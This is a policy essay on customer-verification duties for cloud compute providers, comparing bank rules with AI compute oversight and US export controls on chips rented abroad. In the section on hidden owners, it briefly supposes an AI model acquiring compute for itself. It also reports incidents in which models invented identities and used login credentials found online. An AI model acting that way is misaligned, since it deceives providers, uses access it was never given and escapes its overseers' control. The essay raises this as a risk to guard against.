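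Suppose a new furniture importer opens a bank account. Its papers show that another company owns it, so the bank identifies the woman who controls both. The account then receives $9,000 in cash every day, although the importer never seems to buy any furniture. The bank reports what it saw, without having to prove a crime, and the authorities decide what to do.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending this duty to companies that rent out computing power. At the time, American cloud companies had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry, lowering it as training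 methods improved and raising it if society became better at coping with the models. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The checks would go further than a bank's usual form. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth dates and identity numbers of the beneficial owners, and check these details against government registries. It would ask what the customer wanted the chips for and watch for use that did not fit the answer. It would keep records of the customers it refused.

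Providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on US sanctions lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose funding was unclear. A request for much more compute than today's best models use could also count as high-risk. That would flag any company trying to move well beyond the frontier, even a reputable one. The reports would go to a new office in the Commerce Department, which would write and enforce the rules, drawing on the experience of FinCEN and the export-control staff.

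A provider that files a report can keep serving the customer unless the government intervenes, so the scheme does not license the developer. It becomes part of a licensing regime only if the law also forbids the provider to supply the chips until the customer shows a licence.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint had used the banking analogy more loosely, under the slogan "know your cloud, customer and content". "Content" meant that the public would know when AI had made a picture or a text. Egan and Heim's proposal covers only customers with enough chips to train a frontier model.

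### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a provider could play for a regulator: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, a compute provider protects the building, the machines and the network from people who want to steal a model's weights. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues think that the providers' defences, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

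Record keeping means storing records of who rented which machines and when, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an incident. Verification takes more effort. For example, if a developer tells the government that it trained several small models and no large one, the provider checks whether the developer's chip use is consistent with that claim.

Enforcement is the most important role that compute providers play in licensing. A developer that wanted to train without a licence would need a provider willing to break the law too, and that provider would be risking its business. A provider can easily close an account, but it cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A company with one unlicensed model and nine lawful ones could therefore lose access to all ten.

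### Counting chip-hours

The law sets thresholds in operations, but providers bill by the hour for each chip, so somebody has to convert one into the other:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600)

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in about 96 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million.

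Egan and Heim point out that compute purchases on this scale usually go through a sales team, which may already investigate the customer to check that it can pay. They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or considerably more.

This conversion is rough. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run needs around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours, which is nearly twice as many. Their estimate implies that each chip performs about 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A regulator would have to tell providers which speed to assume.

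Chip-hours also give only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and false starts can bring a developer's total use to between two and four times the compute of the final training run. A customer billed for 69 million chip-hours may therefore not have trained any model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Customer checks would miss small but dangerous models. The start-up's distilled model described earlier took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 830,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips could do that in five weeks, and a large provider would see an order of that size as ordinary.

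### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues spoke to commercial providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect. The table summarises the results.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
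| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, in more detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model is and what it is for | The provider does not see it |

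A provider can therefore count a customer's chips much more reliably than it can confirm the customer's name.

Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training from other work. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, moves data among them in regular patterns and sends little data to the outside world. A service that answers users' questions exchanges data with the internet all day. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and in one set of tests it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved.

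Even if software could spot frontier training that well, it would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, and ten of them are training runs that the customers should have reported. Software that was right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues add that the tests used more uniform jobs than a real data centre would have, and that the patterns will change as training methods do. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model spends much of its training generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

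None of this information reveals a model's purpose. A model trained on medical questions and one trained on methods of attack can use the same chips at the same rate for the same time. Providers normally promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some design their systems so that they cannot. A customer could one day use a sealed area of the chip to prove a single fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without showing anything else. This "confidential computing" was still unproven in routine use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

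*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from i2Coalition, a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, argues for a simpler approach in which providers could rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. This is fair to a provider that cannot inspect what its customers run. But it would add little, because a dishonest customer would sign a false certificate and an honest one would have declared its model anyway. Certificates would be more useful if providers had to compare them with customers' bills and ask about any mismatch.

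### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

The main American attempt at customer checks began as a measure against hackers. Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers from American cloud companies so that their attacks appear to come from inside the United States, where the NSA may not monitor networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who used American clouds to train large models.

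Commerce combined the two in a rule proposed on 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each provider would collect at least a customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have to ask every customer to find out who was foreign, but it would verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control of the customer or held at least 25% of it. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

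A provider would also have to report any deal that it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model capable of helping hackers. Wilfully avoiding the facts would count as knowledge. Commerce would decide later which models counted, perhaps by their training compute. Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts held by foreigners with a record of abuse, or accounts from a country where such abuse was common.

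The proposal was in some ways much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. Its identity checks had no minimum size, so they covered free trials and services that only pass along internet traffic. In other ways it was too narrow. It left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. It also didn't require providers to verify American customers, though Biden's order separately required developers to report large training runs.

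Commerce estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. It did not know how many firms resold cloud services, so it put the number affected at between 25 and 1,837. Checking new accounts and keeping the procedures up to date would together cost between $175,000 and $144 million a year. The higher figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells computing, which Commerce thought unlikely.

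A 20-minute check is reasonable for a customer who rents a few servers, but it would not expose a rich company with something to hide. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of such companies, and Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers do the same for the few customers that can afford a frontier training run.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the threat from hackers, despite declaring it an emergency for almost a decade, and had not explained how the checks would add to its other efforts against them. Some companies had warned earlier that skilled hackers would get around identity checks and that legitimate foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. These are serious objections to checking every small account,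 but they apply less to frontier training, because hardly any cloud, foreign or American, has 30,000 suitable chips to spare.

The proposal appears to be dormant. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of regulation, lists Commerce as still processing the comments. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could probably still finish that half of the proposal. For Chinese customers, it has since instead adopted a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requiring export licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply those customers with significant computing power.

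### California's vetoed cluster rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required compute providers to check American customers as well as foreign ones. The checks would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

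The operator of the computing cluster would then have had to establish the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat these checks before each further use on that scale, log each time the customer accessed the machines, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill would also have given employees some privacy by letting operators accept a company's contact details instead of an individual employee's.

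The operator did not have to report anything unless the state Attorney General asked. The records would have helped investigators after an accident, but the Attorney General would not have known to ask about a secret training run.

The definition of a computing cluster also had a gap, because it covered only clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. If each chip is rated at 10^15, the 30,000 chips in the earlier calculation reach 3 × 10^19, less than a third of that threshold. They could train a covered model in 96 days, yet their operator might have had no duties under the bill. This result depends on how the chips are rated, since they run several times faster on shorter numbers and the definition did not specify a number length.

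An operator would have been fined at most $50,000 for a first violation, a small sum next to the $139 million for the computing time in the example. The California and New York laws that followed dropped the customer checks and, as CSIS notes, impose duties only on developers.

### Developers with their own data centres

A customer check assumes that the customer and the provider are different companies, but Google and Meta run their own data centres. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a machine Microsoft built for it, and Anthropic has close ties to Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with shared finances have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report, since both profit from fast progress.

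Heim and colleagues would count a company's internal use of its computing power as a sale, so that no developer could escape the checks by saying it had no customers. But when Google reports on its own use, the same management answers for both the provider and the customer, so the government would learn little more than if it required the developer to report directly. For these companies, it would need inspectors, protection for whistleblowers, or independent records of who bought the chips. Heim and colleagues also suggest licensing the providers, so that the government could revoke the licence of one that lied.

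Amazon's researchers reported the weaknesses in the filters of Fable 5, a partner's model, so partners do not always protect each other. But Fable 5 was already on sale, and its flaws would probably have become public anyway. Reporting a partner's secret training run would be a harder test of a provider's independence.

The checks are most useful for screening everyone else, such as a start-up with new funding, a foreign company, or a criminal or military group hiding behind an ordinary-looking business. These customers cannot quickly build a data centre of their own, and the government may not know they exist.

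### Split orders and hidden owners

Customers can try to stay below a reporting threshold. When American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some people spread their deposits over several days or accounts. This is called structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several providers.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 32 days from each of three providers in turn. Each provider counts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 10^26 threshold. But each also sees one customer with 30,000 fast chips wired together, which is unusual enough to justify asking the customer about it.

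Front companies are harder to deal with. If five investors each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% that would make them a beneficial owner, so the provider has to work out whether any of them controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule requiring companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who owned them, starting in January 2024, would help. The Treasury exempted American companies from the rule in March 2025.

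The hidden customer might be an AI model. Egan and Heim mention that one could try to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies. A provider could make this harder by insisting on a real legal entity behind every account. Asking only for a name and an email address would do little to stop today's models. In the incidents of July 2026, Mythos 5 invented several identities, and OpenAI's models used login credentials they had found online.

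### Training across distant sites

Customer checks are easiest when all the chips are in one place. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that a large model still had to be trained in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange data and long-distance links are slower than the wiring inside a building.

That was already becoming less true. Google had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines scattered over three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Training across a company's own large sites was therefore much further advanced than training on scattered rented machines.

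If a customer spreads a training run over several sites owned by one provider, the provider can still detect it by adding up the bills. Detection is harder when the sites belong to different providers, because each sees only a smaller cluster. Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so heavy traffic to another company's machines might reveal the arrangement. But engineers make training across distant sites practical largely by reducing that traffic, which also makes such runs harder to spot. A regime that relies on customer checks would then need a lower threshold or a way to combine the providers' reports.

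### The record of bank reporting

Regulators did not enforce the banking rules' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it. This history supports Egan and Heim's advice that regulators should impose substantial penalties early. California's vetoed bill set the maximum penalty for a first violation at $50,000, a tenth of what the Bank of Boston had paid four decades earlier.

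The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. FinCEN requested a budget of only $229 million for 2024, so most of the cost falls on the banks and their customers. None of these figures measures how much money laundering the checks prevent, which one would need to know to call them a success.

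Policing frontier training would be much cheaper than policing banking, because banks have to watch millions of accounts, whereas Epoch AI's forecast implies only about 70 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the decade. If providers spent $1 million investigating the customer behind each model, the total would be about $70 million a year. Each investigation would add less than 1% to the $139 million computing bill in the example. The saving disappears if the law applies the checks to every small cloud account, as the Commerce proposal did.

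Banks and police have had decades to learn what money laundering looks like. AI has no comparable body of cases, nor an established force of investigators to read the reports. A provider told to report "suspicious" training would have little basis for deciding what to report. Specific triggers would work better, such as a certain number of networked chips or an owner the provider cannot identify.

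### Shared reports and foreign clouds

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who may be splitting orders among them. Competitors who exchange customer lists risk breaking antitrust law, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that companies may share information about cyber threats, and the agencies could issue similar guidance for computing power. Providers could also use private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would match only identical names, so it would miss a customer that used a different front company for each order.

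Sending every report to one government office would avoid much of the antitrust problem, and officials could match customers' names against intelligence that no provider has. The reporting duty would have to be broader than the one Egan and Heim propose, because a provider that hosted only a third of a training run might find nothing high-risk to report.

Foreign cloud providers are the larger gap. American companies own most of the world's big data centres, so even a purely American rule would reach far. Over time, though, customers who disliked the checks could move to countries without them. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, addresses this problem by setting common standards and publishing a list of countries that fail to apply them. Banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Egan and Heim want an equivalent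 for computing power, which the United States and its allies could enforce by withholding chips.

Heim and colleagues see a weakness in the comparison. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but fewer agree that frontier AI is dangerous. Some might offer lighter rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. The United States and China also each have reason to fear that the other would use safety reports to spy on its developers.

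### The privacy objection

Cloud customers entrust providers with trade secrets, medical records and private messages. They may trust a provider less if it also works for the government, and they have some reason to. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the protection was too weak.

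The strength of the objection depends on the scheme. Under the Commerce proposal, providers would have collected names, payment details and internet addresses from people with no connection to frontier AI, including anyone who opened a free trial account. Egan and Heim's version covers a small number of companies and uses information that providers mostly already hold for billing. Privacy law also protects people more than companies. A firm that spends $139 million on a training run can reasonably expect to have to identify itself, as it would to a bank lending it the same amount.

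A competitor could still estimate the size of a company's next model from how many chips the company has rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records themselves and pass them on only when they suspect a violation or the law requires it. For foreign customers, providers could report to the customer's own government if it is an ally, and that government would share some of the information with the US government. Both ideas protect confidentiality but make split orders harder to detect, because no single office would see every purchase. An office that did see them all would hold a list of the world's largest training runs, which would be a target for foreign intelligence services.

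## Export licences for data centres with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers makes one kind of customer check compulsory, because operators abroad have to find out who owns their customers to know whether they need a licence. The rule is meant to hold back China, not to make models safe. The licence comes from BIS, the export-control office whose letter led Anthropic to shut down two models in June.

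### Renting a chip and shipping one

Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a computer keeps the computer. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over the internet fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion became important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, because Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still use them remotely from China.

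In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for chip shipments to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country (Greenberg Traurig, *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence to buy chips, but it could rent the same chips from a local firm without one. The requirement also covers Macau and places under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea, but China has by far the largest AI industry among them.

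### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. The rule's stated aim was to balance American technological leadership with protection from malicious actors, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

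BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exception for small orders let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders needed a licence and counted against an allocation for the buyer's country. A company could avoid the national limit by getting its data centres approved as "validated end users", which meant accepting security obligations.

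The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models, initially those trained with at least 10^26 operations, on the control list. It told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside a short list of allies wanted to train such a model, because the customer might take the weights to a country for which an export licence was required, and the provider might then have helped to break the law. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. Renting out chips was still not an export, but sending the resulting model abroad would have been.

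The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that cloud companies would have to track what their largest customers were doing, which would end customer confidentiality. Its *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* also pointed out that the Swedish carmaker Volvo would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations. The rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement to a different section, and some exporters thought that requirement was suspended too. A year later, BIS clarified in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced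 Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, but that data centres already using the chips in good faith could keep using them until further notice.

### Chips for China, on conditions

BIS had meanwhile loosened its policy on sales to China itself. It used to refuse licences to ship advanced chips there by default, but in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, defined as those with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

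The seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples. The buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

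A Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers on behalf of the American government. BIS intends to check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it would struggle to inspect a data centre in Shanghai without the owner's help. The screening requirement is weakest against the Chinese intelligence services, the users who worry Washington most, because the owner may have to help them.

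The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could apply for 200,000 to use in Shanghai, and might be approved. A Chinese company that wanted to buy 100 for its own site in Malaysia would probably be refused, but it could still rent H200s there.

The Remote Access Security Act, the House's January bill, would go further by letting BIS regulate remote access even when nothing is shipped. The bill has not become law, but BIS has since found a way to restrict renting without it.

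### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still requires licences for the chips, not for remote access to them. But whether the chips need a licence can now depend on who will use them remotely. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or the other listed places (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, and it also includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate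 both direct and indirect ownership.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later a company from Hangzhou asks to rent 1,000 of them, which is 15.8 million TPP. The original seller had no reason to suspect this and has done nothing wrong, but the operator now needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This is a full licensing requirement, because the operator may not start the service if BIS never answers the application.

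Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule counts sites together if they share work and data over a network as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But chips that run a recommender can later be switched to training a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption may have little evidence beyond the customer's assurance that this isn't happening.

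BIS also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because it thinks companies there are more likely to pass chips on. American-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the shipments, but they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from those countries. The rule also deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

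| What a Chinese company wants | Licence? | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips for use in China | Yes | Case by case, on conditions |
| More powerful chips for use in China | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| H200-class or better chips for its own site abroad | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| To rent more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case |
| To rent less than that abroad | No | No application |

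### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier calculation of chip-hours, 760 of them do about 3 × 10^17. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The 30,000-chip cluster that could finish it in 96 days is about 40 times the threshold. California's vetoed bill would have applied only to clusters more than a hundred times as powerful as 760 H100s.

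The rule therefore covers customers far below the frontier, but a low threshold is easier to defend here than in a licensing law for frontier models. The same 760 chips could repeat the initial training of DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in about four months. BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which doesn't require a single large cluster. However, a Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s at each of 40 unconnected sites without passing the threshold at any site. The combined 30,000 chips would be awkward to use for one training run but suitable for answering customers' questions.

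### Holding back a rival and making a model safe

BIS describes dangers that a safety regulator would recognise, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Its remedy is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, however careful those companies are. The rule's supporters in Congress also say openly that it is meant to help America compete. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

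The November rule works very differently from a safety licence. If a French company rents 30,000 H100s in Norway to train a model that can break into hospital networks, and a Chinese company rents 1,000 in the same building to train a model that reads X-rays, the operator has to apply for a licence to serve only the Chinese company. A regulator concerned with dangerous models would worry about the French company instead.

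Denying computing power can still contribute to safety. It slows developers whose precautions American officials cannot check, and gives American companies time to test their own models without fear of losing their lead. But the rule doesn't require them to do so. It may also make an agreement with China on frontier safety harder to reach, since Chinese officials could reasonably see any American demand for information about their data centres as another attempt to hold them back.

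The rule may help a future licensing regime most through the record-keeping it requires of foreign data centres. To comply, they need to trace who owns their customers, measure how much computing power each customer uses and add up that use across connected sites. Egan and Heim's scheme would need the same records for customers of every nationality.

### Chips that had already reached China

Before November, shipping restricted chips to Shanghai without a licence was illegal, but renting them to a Chinese customer from a site in Malaysia generally was not.

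Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have moved, but in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. The 1.5 gigawatts would be about 6% of the capacity of China's data centres, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

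Part of the evidence comes from customs records. When a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this trade could be in ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but Nanos and colleagues argue that the servers linked to Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and that only AI servers cost that much. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 in public statistics alone.

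Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at about $3 billion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the gap as consistent with smuggling, not as proof of it. The two estimates cover different years and routes, so they don't conflict. Together they make large-scale smuggling likely, but outsiders can't fully check the 1.5-gigawatt figure because it rests partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

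The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia endorsed the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

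Four days is very little time to establish who is behind a new company that will buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lost his job for a few weeks because of the affair. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the affair.

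The licence requirement for five more countries should make the Malaysian route harder to use. It will do less about chips that smugglers buy inside the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source.

### First effects on Chinese developers and cloud companies

Chinese companies began to react before the rule appeared. On 12 November Reuters reported that they were hurrying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, in a story that The Business Times carried as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people, who said the companies feared that the Nvidia scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress.

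Since then, sellers have stopped more trade than the rule forbids. According to reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of the affected customers may have no connection with China. Sellers have good reason to wait until they know how BIS will treat applications, so a licence requirement can halt lawful trade before officials have refused any application.

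The effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear. It will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how far developers can make do with smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

### Objections to the rule

Operators complain, with some justification, that the government has changed its position on what they were allowed to do. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that signed a five-year contract with a Chinese customer in 2024 could cite two BIS opinions that export law did not cover such a service. The 90-day period and case-by-case review soften the change, but the operator may still have to break its contract in February if BIS has not answered its licence application by then.

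The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so under a broad reading of "linked data centres" a worldwide network could count as a single site, and its Chinese customers might then share an allowance of 760 H100s. A narrow reading would let operators stay under the threshold by splitting orders on paper. BIS has to choose between burdening honest companies and helping evasive ones, but it could reduce the problem by raising the threshold for operators that report their Chinese customers' total use.

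The ownership test will also produce some odd results, as it would have under the Diffusion Rule. A data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to Volvo for work on driver-assistance software would need a licence if Geely counts as Volvo's ultimate parent. BIS could approve the rental through case-by-case review if it has enough staff to process the application. But the test mostly spares providers from having to examine what their customers run, and that burden was SemiAnalysis' main complaint about the earlier rule.

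Critics also question how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also put the rule into force before inviting comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. It had a good reason to do so, because Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity in response to rumours, and a formal proposal would have given them months to do it. The unusual authorship is harder to defend, because the staff who normally write export rules are the most likely to notice a gap or an unworkable definition.

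Export controls have a large gap within the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad. This is not an export, because the chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act might allow BIS to cover such sites, because it concerns access rather than shipment. For now, Chinese companies have a reason to move their work from Malaysia to Texas, where American officials could at least inspect the data centres.

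## The regulator and its private verifiers

BIS can license chip exports because it has run export controls for decades, but no American office has comparable experience with AI models. A licensing regime would need people who can build tests, judge a safety case and make a rich company wait. The government could employ these people itself or rely on private firms.

### The public testing offices

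CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by counting a loan from a federal technology fund, and estimates that even a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISI "tiny". If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

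Britain's AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026). A government can therefore build such an office fairly quickly if it is willing to pay.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, the third head to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November ABC News found that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Ted Budd had written to two White House officials about reports that the centre was under orders to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI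 Letter* (2026)).

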